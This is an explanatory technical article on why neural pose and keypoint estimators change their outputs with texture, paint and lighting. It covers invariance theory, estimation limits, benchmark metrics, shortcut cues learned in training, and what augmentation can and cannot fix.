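# Why learned keypoint and pose estimates depend on texture and lighting

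## What a pose estimator computes and what should not affect it

Pose estimation means working out from an image where an object is and which way it faces. For a rigid object, the result is six numbers, three for position relative to the camera and three for orientation, called a 6D pose. A robot needs the pose to pick up a part, and a headset needs it to attach a virtual label to a real machine. Most current systems use a neural network to help estimate the pose, but the network's output can change with things that don't affect the pose, such as the object's paint or the lamp above it.

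Suppose we photograph a toy truck with a fixed camera, then repaint the truck, change the lamp, return the truck to the same position and photograph it again. The pose is the same in both pictures, but nearly every pixel is different. A pose estimation network will usually return slightly different poses for the two pictures.

Laboratories have built similar setups. In *PIXIE*, Jungemeyer, Magaña and colleagues (2026) assembled four LEGO objects in three colourings each and estimated their poses from a 3D model without colour. In *SenseShift6D*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2025) varied the lighting while leaving the objects' colours unchanged. They fixed a camera and a household object in a darkroom and used five lamp brightnesses, 13 exposure times and nine settings of gain, the amplification of the sensor's signal. Three networks they had trained on the same objects lost 7 to 10 percentage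 points of accuracy when the lamps varied and the camera stayed on automatic exposure.

### Geometry, appearance and two kinds of invariance

Write the image as

I = R(s, a)

where s is the geometry of the scene (the object's shape, its pose, and camera geometry such as focal length) and a is its appearance: surface colour, texture, material, lighting, and camera settings such as exposure. R stands for whatever turns a scene into pixels, be it physics or a graphics program. The target is some function g(s). For object pose, g simply picks the six pose numbers out of s. The estimator is a function h that receives the image, plus at most some fixed facts such as the camera's calibration and a 3D model of the object, so its answer is h(R(s, a)).

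Target invariance is the fact that g(s) has no a in it. Repaint the truck and the true pose stays put. Estimator invariance is a different and much more demanding property:

h(R(s, a)) = h(R(s, a′)) for every geometry s and every pair of appearances a and a′.

Where the equality fails, the distance between the two sides is the appearance sensitivity, in degrees, centimetres or pixels, with s held fixed.

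An estimator's output can depend on the lighting even when its target does not. Suppose a white square plate faces a camera with a lamp beside the lens, and the target is the plate's distance d. The plate's width in the image is proportional to 1/d, and its brightness, in suitable units, is a/d², where a is the strength of the lamp. An estimator could compute the distance from either the width or the brightness, and with the lamp at strength 1 both rules are exactly right at every distance. If the lamp's strength is raised to 4, a plate at 2 metres has brightness 4/2² = 1, the same as a plate at 1 metre had before. The width rule still gives 2 metres, but the brightness rule now gives 1. If every test picture had been taken with the lamp at strength 1, no accuracy score would have distinguished the two estimators.

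If a change of appearance moves an estimate by δ, then at least one of the two estimates is wrong by δ/2 or more, because the true pose is the same in both images. An estimator that is sensitive to appearance is therefore inaccurate on some images. However, low sensitivity does not guarantee accuracy. A function that returns the same pose for every image has no appearance sensitivity, but it is wrong whenever the true pose differs from the one it returns.

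*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) defines a property that closely matches estimator invariance. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to a factor z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where X(z) and X(z′) are the inputs that the same case would produce under two values of z. Achille and Soatto define invariance statistically in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017). They call a variable a nuisance if it affects the data but carries no information about the task, and they call a network's internal representation of an image invariant if it carries no information about the nuisance. *Visual Representations* (2014) stresses that what counts as a nuisance depends on the task. For a program that estimates the direction of the light, the truck's pose would be a nuisance.

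The statistical version can differ from target invariance on real datasets. Suppose the trucks in a set of photographs face left in morning light and right in evening light. Light carries information about pose in that dataset, so it is not a nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense, even though changing the light does not change a truck's pose.

Independence is also too weak a test of the estimator. Suppose trucks stand 10 degrees to the left or right equally often, and an estimator is correct under lamp A but swaps left and right under lamp B. Under either lamp, half its answers are left and half are right, so the answers are statistically independent of the lamp, even though switching the lamp flips every one of them. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) makes the general point that independences in observed data give little assurance about how invariant a predictor is. Showing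 the estimator the same scene under two appearances tests invariance directly.

### How estimators get from pixels to a pose

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a formula that measures how far the network's outputs on a set of example images are from known answers. Pose networks get many of their examples from graphics software, since a program that draws an object already has its exact pose. For example, *DOPER* (Hadfield, Degirmenci and Tremblay, 2026) renders a 3D model of the object under varied viewpoints, distances, lighting, materials and backgrounds. This kind of loss measures error on the training images, but it has no term that penalizes different answers for images with the same pose.

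Many estimators go through keypoints, which are fixed, named points on the object, such as a wing tip. The 3D model supplies their positions on the object, and the network predicts where each one appears in the image, usually by way of a heatmap, a grid of scores with one score per image location. A calculation called Perspective-n-Point (PnP) then finds the pose. If pₖ is the position of keypoint k on the model and vₖ its predicted position in the image, PnP looks for the rotation Q and translation t that minimise

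Σₖ ‖vₖ − π(Q pₖ + t)‖²

where π is the camera's projection of a 3D point onto the image. (Most papers write the rotation as R, a letter that here already stands for image formation.) Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, apply such a pipeline to overhead pictures of a parked airliner with 23 keypoints spread over its surface; Hadfield and colleagues use 64 per object. Denser variants predict a 3D surface point for every pixel of the object, which according to *HccePose(BF)* (2025) generally gives more accurate poses. In the basic pipeline PnP receives no pixels, so paint and light can reach the pose only by moving the predicted points.

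Direct regression skips the intermediate step and predicts the pose numbers straight from the pixels. This mapping is hard to learn because pose is a highly non-linear and often ambiguous function of the image, and *Yolo-Key-6D* (2026) gives this as the reason early regression networks could settle on poor solutions. The encoding of rotation also caused problems. PoseCNN, an early example, produced quaternions, a four-number code in which nearly identical orientations can have codes far apart. Later work replaced it with a continuous six-number code, as *TinyDETR-Pose* (2026) recounts. Some networks combine regression with an intermediate step. GDR-Net, for example, predicts dense correspondences between image and model and uses them to guide the regression. A pure regressor has no stage that separates geometry from appearance, and any input pixel can influence any of the pose numbers.

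Render-and-compare methods work in the opposite direction, drawing the 3D model in candidate poses and comparing each drawing with the photograph. They rank the candidates by how well they match, or adjust them to improve the match. They search for the pose whose rendering R(s, a₀) best fits I, where a₀ is the appearance stored with the model. If someone has repainted the object since the model was made, a₀ is wrong, and the comparison has to tolerate the mismatch.

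Jungemeyer and colleagues try to remove a₀ altogether. They render only depth and surface direction, match those maps to the photograph with a pretrained matching network, and pass the matches to PnP. On their LEGO images the median error was 0.36 cm, against 1.69 cm for FoundPose and 5.61 cm for GigaPose, two methods that rely on the object's appearance. Some of the LEGO objects also had assembly defects, but these probably don't explain the other two methods' larger errors, which hardly changed when the correct geometry was supplied. The renderings are free of appearance, but the photograph is not, and a learned network still has to process it, so Jungemeyer and colleagues overstate their result when they call the method inherently invariant to texture. Discarding appearance also loses useful information. On LineMOD Occluded, a benchmark whose objects have distinctive surfaces, the method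 scored 19.4%, while FoundPose scored 39.6%.

### Units of error

The simplest measures compare one predicted quantity with its true value. Benchmarks for objects also place the whole 3D model in the predicted and true poses and compare the results. Benchmarks for people compare predicted body joints with the true ones.

| Measure | Unit | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | pixels | Predicted and true image position of a keypoint |
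| Rotation error | degrees | The angle of the single turn between estimated and true orientation |
| Translation error | mm or cm | Estimated and true position of the object |
| ADD | cm, or % of object diameter | Mean distance between model points in the estimated pose and the same points in the true pose |
| MSSD | cm, or % of object diameter | The largest such distance, allowing for the object's symmetries |
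| MSPD | pixels | The largest distance between projected points in the image, allowing for symmetries |
| VSD | share of pixels | How much of the visible surface differs in depth by more than a tolerance |
| MPJPE | mm | Mean distance between estimated and true body joints |
| Maximum joint error | mm | The distance for the worst joint |

For scale, *ClothHMR* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports mean joint errors between 47 and 91 mm for the methods it compares on the THuman2.0 dataset. Researchers studying human pose often shift, rotate and rescale the predicted skeleton to fit the true one before measuring error (Procrustes alignment), which removes any error in the body's overall orientation.

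Object benchmarks mostly report recall, the share of objects whose error stays under a threshold. A common threshold for ADD is 10% of the object's diameter, as in *6D Pose Estimation via Keypoint Heatmap Regression with RGB-D Residual Neural Networks* (2026). Han and colleagues use a stricter 5% and also report the area under the curve (AUC) of recall against threshold, from 0 to 10%. BOP, a benchmark with public competitions since 2017, averages recall over a range of thresholds for each of three errors, MSSD, MSPD and VSD. The mean of the three results is the average recall (AR). *FAST GDRNPP* (2024) gives the thresholds as 5% to 50% of the diameter for MSSD and 5 to 50 pixels for MSPD in an image 640 pixels wide. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025) reports a best AR of 85.6 for objects seen in training and,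 with a depth camera, 82.1 for new objects.

These scores measure sensitivity to appearance only indirectly. If a coat of paint raises the error from 1% of the object's diameter to 4%, recall at the 5% threshold does not change. If it raises the error from 4.9% to 5.1%, a pose that counted as correct now counts as a failure.

According to *6-DoF Pose Estimation of Household Objects for Robotic Manipulation* (2022), the BOP benchmark treats an object as symmetric only if a rotation leaves its appearance, as well as its shape, nearly unchanged. A bare tin can counts as symmetric until a label is added. So surface markings can change which poses the benchmark accepts as correct, even though they don't change the object's pose.

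### Which changes leave the target alone

Texture, material, lighting, exposure and gain all belong to a, and changing them does not change the pose. Moving the object or the camera changes s, and the estimate should change by the corresponding amount. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (Nugent, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction among twelve kinds of change for depth estimation, the task of using a single image to predict the distance at every pixel. Relighting a scene or swapping wood for metal leaves the true depth map unchanged, so these changes can be drastic. Rotating an object alters the depth map, so the paper keeps such changes small.

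But some geometric changes don't affect the target. Zooming in increases the camera's focal length and moves nearly every keypoint in the image, while the object's pose stays the same. PnP needs the new focal length to account for the zoom. One of Nugent and colleagues' background swaps puts a chair underwater, which changes the geometry of everything except the chair.

Occlusion does not fit this scheme well. Nugent and colleagues also build a cage of bars around an object so that it hides 10 to 40% of the surface. The object does not move, but the bars add new geometry and remove evidence about the pose. If the target is a depth map, the bars change the target too, because some pixels that showed the object now show a bar.

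Clothing raises the same difficulty for human pose, where the target is the position of the joints. A printed pattern changes only the appearance of a shirt, while a long coat also hides the hips and knees. *Are Pose Estimators Ready for the Open World?* (Kister, Sárándi et al., 2024) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures with the same intended 3D pose and one changed attribute. It counted a prediction as degraded when the maximum joint error grew by more than 50 mm. Coats and long jackets degraded up to 30% of predictions, and changing the pattern of a shirt degraded up to 20%. Hidden limbs cannot explain the shirt result, provided that the generator kept the pose as instructed. Pairs that failed an automatic check were discarded.

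The figure for coats is harder to interpret because swapping a T-shirt for a parka introduces two causes at once. Gao and colleagues point to how loose garments cover the body and to how rare they are in training data.

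## Why even a perfect estimator would depend on appearance

More training pictures could make up for parkas being rare, but the cloth would still hide the knees. Paint and light can also remove evidence, even when nothing blocks the view. A camera records only light, so a picture shows an object's shape and position only through differences in brightness and colour. If we place a matte white box in front of a white wall and light both evenly enough, the edges of the box disappear from the picture, and no estimator can work out the box's pose from those pixels.

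### How precisely an image fixes a position

Suppose we know exactly what a pattern looks like and want to measure how far it has shifted sideways. If the brightness near an edge changes by g grey levels per pixel of distance, a small shift of δ pixels changes the value recorded there by about gδ. Camera noise also changes that value, by a random amount with standard deviation σ. Dividing the observed change by g gives an estimate of the shift with standard deviation σ/g. Each pixel supplies its own estimate, and the best weighted average of them all reaches the limit in

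standard deviation ≥ σ / √(Σₖ gₖ²)

where gₖ is the gradient at pixel k. This is the Cramér-Rao bound, a general theorem of statistics, applied to a shifted pattern. It holds for every unbiased estimator, meaning one whose errors average to zero over many noisy pictures of the same scene.

If a logo has 80 edge pixels, a gradient of 10 grey levels per pixel and noise of 5 grey levels, one edge pixel alone locates it to within 0.5 pixels, and all 80 together locate it to within 5/√(80 × 10²) ≈ 0.056 pixels. Repainting the logo with half the contrast reduces the gradient to 5 grey levels per pixel and doubles the limit to about 0.11 pixels.

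Dimming the lamp does less harm when most of the noise comes from the random arrival of photons, because that noise shrinks along with the light. *Interactive simulation and visualization of point spread functions in single molecule imaging* (2023) gives the formula for this case, in which each squared gradient is divided by the pixel's intensity. Halving the light quarters the squared gradient and halves the intensity, so the limit rises by a factor of √2, or 41%. Turning up the gain does not recover the loss, since it amplifies the noise along with the signal. Too much light drives pixels to their maximum value, where they have no gradient and drop out of the sum.

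*Fundamental Limits in Multi-image Alignment* (Aguerrebere, Delbracio and colleagues, 2016) derives the bound for two-dimensional shifts. If every gradient points the same way, as along one straight edge, the formula's denominator is zero because movement along the edge can't be measured. If the pattern isn't known in advance and the estimator has to align noisy images with each other, the bound on the variance doubles, which would turn our 0.056 pixels into 0.079. In the paper's experiments, a standard estimator reached the bound when the signal was strong. Below a certain signal-to-noise ratio, its error rose far above the bound, until alignment became impossible. So as a scene gets darker, we should expect precision to decline slowly and then the estimator to fail fairly suddenly.

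The same calculation works for all six pose numbers. Muthukkumar (2025), in *Multi-Agent Pose Uncertainty*, uses a differentiable renderer, a graphics program that also computes how much each pixel would change if the pose changed slightly. These rates of change form a matrix J with one row per pixel and six columns. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixel noise, the information about the pose is

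JᵀΣ⁻¹J

and the inverse of this matrix is a lower bound on the covariance of the estimated pose. For the pose of a camera in a known scene, the bound came to 0.4° and 1.3 cm with rich texture, and to 5.1° and 21 cm with little texture.

These figures are rough. The textured and untextured scenes came mostly from different datasets, so their geometry differed too. A conventional method for computing uncertainty also gave values below the supposed minimum, 0.2° and 0.9 cm in the textured scenes. A tenfold difference is still plausible because the bound depends so directly on the gradients.

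### Why the best guess moves towards the typical pose

Low contrast can also push estimates in one direction. Suppose parts arrive on a tray with orientations scattered around 0° with standard deviation τ, and the image alone gives an orientation x with standard deviation s. (Here s is a measure of spread, not the scene geometry of the previous section.) If both spreads are Gaussian, the estimate with the smallest mean squared error is a weighted average of x and the typical orientation, 0°. The weight on the typical orientation is

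s² / (s² + τ²)

Suppose τ is 10° and the image indicates an angle of 20°. With s = 2°, the weight is about 4% and the estimate is 19.2°. Halving the contrast doubles s to 4° and lowers the estimate to 17.2°. In very poor light, with s = 10°, the estimate falls to 10°. The part is in the same position in all three cases, and the estimator computes each estimate correctly.

Ignoring the prior (the estimator's information about which poses are common) would remove this shift but make the estimates worse overall. With s = 10°, the typical error over many parts would be 10° without the prior and 7.1° with it. A network trained to minimise squared error should learn a similar pull towards the poses common in its training set.

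Human vision provides the classic case. People see a low-contrast pattern as moving more slowly than a high-contrast pattern with the same speed. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, explained this with two assumptions: measurements of brightness are noisy, and slow motions are more common than fast ones. For motion along a line, their best estimate of a true speed v is, on average,

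v × Σgₖ² / (Σgₖ² + σ²/τ²)

where τ is now the spread of the prior around zero speed. Since s² = σ²/Σgₖ², the weight on zero speed is again s²/(s² + τ²). The sum of squared gradients that limits precision also sets the size of the bias.

Contrast can also change the perceived direction of motion. A thin rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally at high contrast and diagonally at low contrast, while a fat one appears to move horizontally at both. Weiss and colleagues' model reproduces this, and with one adjustable parameter it fitted the directions three subjects reported for rhombuses ranging from thin to fat.

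The model predicts the perceived speed of striped patterns less accurately. When people compare two patterns, perceived speed depends almost linearly on the ratio of their contrasts and hardly at all on their overall contrast. The basic model predicts neither result. Weiss and colleagues also assumed the preference for slow speeds without measuring how common slow motions are. Their work shows that a sensible estimator can make errors that depend on contrast, but it is weaker evidence that human vision performs this exact calculation.

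### Objects whose shape does not settle the pose

For some objects, such as the bare tin can in the previous section, shape gives no information about part of the pose. *On Object Symmetries and 6D Pose Estimation from Images* (2019) states the general problem that two images of a symmetrical object can be identical even though the poses differ. A printed label makes it possible to determine the can's rotation about its axis, but only for an estimator that uses the print.

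A short argument shows that full invariance to paint is incompatible with finding the rotation. Let R(θ, print) be the image of the printed can turned by θ, and R(θ, blank) the image of the same can painted plain. For any two angles θ and θ′,

h(R(θ, print)) = h(R(θ, blank)) = h(R(θ′, blank)) = h(R(θ′, print))

The outer equalities hold because h is invariant to paint, and the middle one holds because the plain can looks the same at both angles. So h gives the same answer for every rotation of the printed can. If all rotations are equally likely, h's average error about the axis is 90°.

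Even an estimator that uses the print on a can to infer its rotation depends on the label being in its usual position. If someone glues the label on 30° away from that position, the picture is identical to one of the original can turned by 30°. The estimate will be off by 30°, and no method could avoid this error from that picture alone.

*MatchU* (2024) gives the example of a regular tetrahedron with one red face and three white ones. An earlier method that described only the surface's geometry produced the same descriptors on all four faces. MatchU, which also uses colour, gave the red face different descriptors. A plain tetrahedron looks the same after any of twelve rotations. When the red face is visible, only three of them leave it looking the same, so colour removes most of the ambiguity but not all of it.

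Ambiguity depends on the view as well as the object. A mug's orientation is clear when its handle is visible but uncertain when the handle is hidden behind it. *Explaining the Ambiguity of Object Detection and 6D Pose From Visual Data* (2018) tested a network that gives several candidate poses for each picture. The network recognised 82% of the views that people had labelled ambiguous, based on the visible texture and shape, and more than 99% of those they had labelled unambiguous.

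Viewing distance also matters, because a mark that breaks a symmetry may be too small to see from far away. BOP-Distrib, a benchmark described in *Corr2Distrib* (2025), covers 30 industrial objects and lists the valid poses for each image, taking occlusion and viewing distance into account. Poor light could hide the same marks. An estimator that reports all plausible poses should then report more poses, so its correct output changes with the lighting even though the object's pose stays the same.

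### What unknown light and paint can imitate

*In search of illumination invariants* (Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, 2000) proved that, for matte objects in general, no property of an image depends on the object but never on the lighting. A matte, or Lambertian, surface looks equally bright from every direction, and its brightness is proportional to its albedo (the fraction of light it reflects) times the cosine of the angle at which the light arrives.

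Given any two pictures, say one of a teapot and one of a cat, their proof constructs a single surface that looks like the teapot under one lamp and like the cat under another. Each pixel's brightness is proportional to the surface's albedo there, which is the same in both pictures, so dividing one brightness by the other cancels the albedo and leaves an equation for the surface's slope. When one lamp shines from the camera's direction and an equally strong one from exactly the side, the ratio is the slope towards the side lamp. Adding up the slopes along each row gives the surface, and we can then choose its albedo to match the pictures. A function that ignores lighting has to give both pictures the same value, because one object could have produced both. Since the two pictures were arbitrary, it has to give every picture the same value.

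The theorem assumes distant point lamps, smooth pictures without black areas and complete freedom to choose the object's shape and paint. Pose estimation usually starts with a known shape, which removes much of that freedom. If the paint is also known, a single distant lamp adds three unknowns, two for its direction and one for its strength. An estimator can search over lamps as well as poses, and with thousands of pixels to match, often only one pose will fit. In that case the theorem doesn't rule out a pose estimate that is unaffected by the lamp.

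Unknown paint is a much harder problem, even when the shape is known. If a matte object of known shape is in a fixed pose, with a lamp near the camera, we can produce any picture inside its outline by choosing the paint at each point. An estimator that is invariant to every possible paint job must therefore give the same answer for all pictures with the same outline, so it can use only the outline. That may be enough to determine the pose of an irregular bracket, but the outline of a can does not show how far the can has turned about its axis.

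Real surfaces rarely have such contrived paint, so features that usually survive a change of light are useful even without a guarantee. Chen and colleagues found one such feature, the direction of the image gradient, which is the direction in which brightness changes fastest. On a flat printed surface, the print determines this direction wherever the lamp is. They tested it by recognising ten faces from one frontally lit picture of each. For lamps 50 to 77 degrees to the side, comparing gradient directions gave 1.4% errors and plain image correlation gave 65%. A method that modelled each face under all lighting, including cast shadows, made no errors, but it needed several training pictures per face.

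A related result concerns depth. In *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity* (1999), Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille explain why a shallow relief carving can look fully rounded from the front. They describe the surface by its depth f(x, y) behind each image point and change it to

λf(x, y) + μx + νy

which flattens or stretches the surface and adds a slant. With a matching change of paint and lamps, the new surface produces exactly the same set of images as the old one, shadows included. To see why, let b be the surface's normal vector multiplied by its albedo, and l the direction and strength of the lamp. The brightness is b·l. The change of shape and paint turns b into Gb for some matrix G, and if we also turn the lamp into (Gᵀ)⁻¹l, the product stays the same.

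The result requires a matte surface, distant lamps, unknown paint and an orthographic view, which is approximately what a camera sees from far away. Under those conditions, taking more pictures from the same viewpoint with different lighting does not settle the object's depth, and neither do small movements. In a simulation with a human head, turning the true head by 5° looked nearly the same as turning a flattened copy by 7° or an elongated one by 3.5°. A rotation estimate made without knowing the object's depth could be wrong by a similar proportion.

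A 3D model of the object removes most of this ambiguity, because stretching or slanting a surface in this way changes distances between its points, and no change of pose can do that to a rigid object. An ambiguity between a surface and its depth reversal can remain. Belhumeur and colleagues show that when the paint is known, only the choice between f and −f is left, and that cast shadows can settle it. The reversed surface does not correspond to another pose of the same object for most solid objects, but it does for a flat plate. Seen from far away, a plate tilted 20° to the left has the same outline and foreshortened print as one tilted 20° to the right, and a lamp on the opposite side makes the shading match as well. Moving the camera closer helps, since perspective then makes the nearer edge look longer.

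### Separating irreducible from excess sensitivity

Given these limits, it makes sense to divide an estimator's sensitivity to appearance into two parts. Irreducible sensitivity is what the best possible estimator would show with the same images and prior information. Excess sensitivity is the rest, which comes from what the network learned, such as using brightness to estimate distance.

Vision scientists have long made a similar comparison using an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the information in a stimulus. People rely heavily on horizontal structure to tell faces apart, but this structure also carries more of the useful information, so the preference could simply reflect the images. *Sensitivity to Information Conveyed by Horizontal Contours is Correlated with Face Identification* therefore computes efficiency, the squared ratio of the contrast the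 ideal observer needs to the contrast a person needs.

For pose, we could run an ideal observer on rendered images, since the true pose and the noise are then known. The steps would be:

1. Render the object in one pose under two appearances and add realistic camera noise.
2. For each noisy picture, render a fine grid of candidate poses and compute how probable the picture would be under each.
3. Multiply by how common each pose is, and take the best estimate or the set of plausible poses.
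4. Repeat with fresh noise, and record how the average answer and its scatter differ between the appearances.
5. Give the same pictures to the network and compare.

When the object is unambiguous and the signal is strong, Muthukkumar's matrix gives the scatter with much less computation. It needs care with symmetric objects. *The Geometric Observability Index* (2026) points out that pose directions with zero information have no finite variance bound. Muthukkumar recommends the pseudoinverse, the usual substitute when a matrix has no inverse, but it would give a variance of zero in those directions.

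The result also depends on what we let the ideal observer know. If it knows the lamp and the paint exactly, it will look better than any estimator that has to work them out. Aguerrebere and colleagues' treatment of unknown patterns contains the standard correction. Split the information matrix into a block P for the pose, a block A for the unknown appearance and a block C for how the two overlap. The information left about the pose is

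P − CᵀA⁻¹C

The subtracted term accounts for changes of pose that could look the same as a change of appearance. If the white plate in the previous section is lit by a lamp of unknown strength, this term cancels all the information about distance that comes from brightness and leaves only the information from the plate's width.

Unknown patterns limit ideal observers in practice too. *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance* describes an ideal observer that estimates speed in movies made from natural images. Differences between the movies' patterns were an important limit on its accuracy, and human performance varied in a similar way.

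A rough calculation can show that a network is more sensitive to appearance than a perfect estimator would be. If noise limits the accuracy of a high-contrast keypoint to 0.056 pixels, and new paint of equal contrast moves the network's prediction by 3 pixels, missing information can't plausibly explain the shift, provided the network can recognise the point in either paint. The direction of the error also helps identify its cause. In the tray example, losing contrast moves the best estimate towards the typical orientation, so a consistent shift away from that orientation would have to come from the network.

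An estimator can reasonably be expected to give the same pose for a printed can under different lamps and exposures, as long as the print is legible. If it had to give the same pose whatever paint was on the can, it could no longer estimate the can's rotation about its axis. When the print is too dark to read, an estimator can at best give the can's position and the direction of its axis, and report the rotation as unknown.

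## How training lets appearance into the estimate, and what random textures change

Networks become too sensitive to texture and lighting because training strengthens any cue that reduces the loss on the training images. If shading or paint helped with those images, the network will use it, even though relying on it may cause errors once someone moves the lamp or repaints the object.

Suppose a network can estimate a part's orientation from its outline, with errors of standard deviation 2°, and from its shading, with errors of 1°. Every training image has the same lamp. If the two errors are independent and average zero, the estimate with the smallest mean squared error is a weighted average, with each cue's weight proportional to one over its variance. The variances are 4 and 1, so the best weights are 0.2 for the outline and 0.8 for the shading. The combined error is

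√(0.2² × 2² + 0.8² × 1²) = √0.8 ≈ 0.9°

compared with 2° for the outline alone. Now someone moves the lamp, and the shading cue reads 10° too high. The part has not turned, and the outline still gives the same answer, but the estimate shifts by 0.8 × 10° = 8°. As with the white plate, tests under the original lamp would not reveal the problem.

Training on images in which the lamp moves would change the weights. If this adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10° to the shading cue, the cue's variance becomes 1 + 100 = 101 and its best weight drops to 4/(4 + 101), or about 0.04. The same movement of the lamp then shifts the estimate by only 0.4°. Under the original lamp, however, the error rises from 0.9° to 1.9° because the network now relies almost entirely on the outline. A network that could estimate the lamp's position from the image might keep some of the lost accuracy by correcting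 the shading cue instead of ignoring it.

### Where the misleading cues come from

Training sets for pose contain many regularities like the fixed lamp. A 3D model usually comes with a single texture, so a logo on it always marks the same face. Lamps are usually above the object, so surfaces that face up tend to be brighter. If a renderer uses only a few materials, highlights always move across the object in the same way when it turns. If a part always lies on the same tray, its shadow on the tray may be as good a cue to its orientation as the part itself.

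*RoboLight* (2026) reports tests of a robot under lighting that differed from its training conditions. The robot used Diffusion Policy, which learns movements from demonstrations. The tests halved the blue component of the light, the output of the lamps on the right, or the overall brightness. Most failures occurred because the robot misjudged the object's position. The gripper closed without securing the object, and the robot continued the stacking motion without it. Diffusion Policy outputs movements rather than poses, so these results are only indirect evidence about pose estimators.

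Researchers have identified the cues more precisely in depth estimation. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019), van Dijk and de Croon examined MonoDepth, a network trained on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car. They pasted other cars into the scenes and varied their size and their height in the picture separately. Moving a car up the picture increased its estimated distance, with a slight overestimate, but shrinking it in place made no difference. Height in the picture is a good guide to distance when the road is flat and the camera doesn't tilt, as in nearly all the training images. When they cropped the pictures to imitate a tilt, the estimated horizon moved by only about 70% of the true amount, and the estimated distances to obstacles also changed.

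MonoDepth also depended on shadows. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, neither appeared as an obstacle in its depth map. After they added a dark shadow under each, the network detected both, although it cut the fridge off at the gap between its doors. Nearly every car in KITTI has such a shadow, so a dark edge on the road was a reliable sign of an obstacle during training.

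Colour mattered much less. The average depth error was 12.4% of the true depth on the original images, 13.0% on grey versions and 12.8% on versions with false colours. Filling each object with one flat colour raised the error to 19.2% or 24.4%, depending on the colours. That change removes shading and internal edges along with the texture, so we can't tell which of them the network relied on.

Much newer models still rely on cues that are usually right. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, showed eleven vision-language models pictures and asked which of two objects was closer. In photographs, the lower object was the closer one in 76% of the pairs with a clear difference in height in the image. In rendered scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 94.4% of the time when height and size both pointed to the right object, but 42.8% of the time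 when height pointed to the wrong one. Yet a linear classifier applied to the model's internal features for the two objects picked the closer one in 99.0% of those same wrong-height cases.

These results involve height and size, which are geometric cues, rather than texture or lighting, but they show that a network can contain the right information and still base its answer on something else. Zou and Marttinen strengthened the depth signal inside Qwen3-VL-8B without retraining it, and accuracy on the difficult cases rose from 42.8% to 71.4%. A pose network that has learned to rely on shading might likewise contain a good estimate based on the outline.

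### Texture bias and what replaced it

The best-known claim about such cues, called texture bias, comes from image classification. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly named the shape, while convolutional networks (CNNs), which process an image with small sliding filters, mostly named the texture. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

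Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute that interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). The "texture" in these pictures also included colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured what fraction of the original accuracy remained. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and suppressed local shape by cutting the picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces.

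| Observer | Accuracy kept with texture smoothed | Accuracy kept with pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50 (a CNN), basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| ViT (a transformer) | 92% | 64% |
| CLIP (a transformer trained on pictures with captions) | 95% | 76% |

On this evidence, the older CNN depended mainly on local shape, such as the form of a wheel or an ear. Transformers, which let every patch of the image influence every other, did not clearly differ from a CNN with modern training. Training data also mattered, since the same CNN design relied more on texture after training on satellite images and more on colour after training on medical images.

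The smoothing filter removed only about half of the fine detail, by Burgert and colleagues' own measures, so some usable texture remained. Removing a cue is also different from changing it. If the part's shading disappeared, an estimator that recognised the loss could fall back on the outline and have an error of about 2°, whereas misleading shading moved the estimate by 8°. Repainting an object replaces its texture, so Geirhos and colleagues' experiment is closer to the problem in pose estimation, despite its flaws.

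A more recent experiment replaced textures with ones that did not suggest a different object. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the features of 25 pretrained transformers to tell whether each image patch belonged to the main object or the background. The classifiers learned from ordinary photographs and were tested on pictures with the same outlines, but with random textures or colours filling the object and the background. Accuracy did not fall at all for several models, but it fell substantially for most of the models originally trained to name objects. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

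Some pretrained features still represent an object's outline when its surface is repainted, but a pose network built on them can also use other features. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examined DINO, a transformer pretrained without labels, and sorted the features that matter for depth into three main groups. One group responds to perspective lines, but the second responds to shadows and soft gradients of light, and the third to sudden changes in texture.

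### What augmentation covers

The usual remedy is augmentation, which changes the training images at random but keeps the correct answers the same. If brightness varies from image to image, absolute brightness becomes an unreliable cue, and its weight should fall, as the shading cue's did when the lamp moved.

Training constrains the network only on the changes it includes. If the training images range from half to double normal brightness, two networks can give identical answers throughout that range and very different ones at four times normal brightness. The kind of change matters as well as its size. Multiplying all the pixels by two imitates a longer exposure but doesn't move the shadows, so it can't prepare a network for a lamp in a new place.

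In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) show the effect of a limited training range in a small experiment with handwritten digits. They trained a network on digits rotated by up to 72° either way, or shifted by up to 4 pixels, and tested it on larger changes. Accuracy was highest inside the trained range and fell sharply outside it. A network with a built-in way to undo rotations and shifts was almost as accurate outside the range as inside it. That method relies on each change being a small step repeated, but no such simple rule describes how an image changes when a lamp moves around a shiny object.

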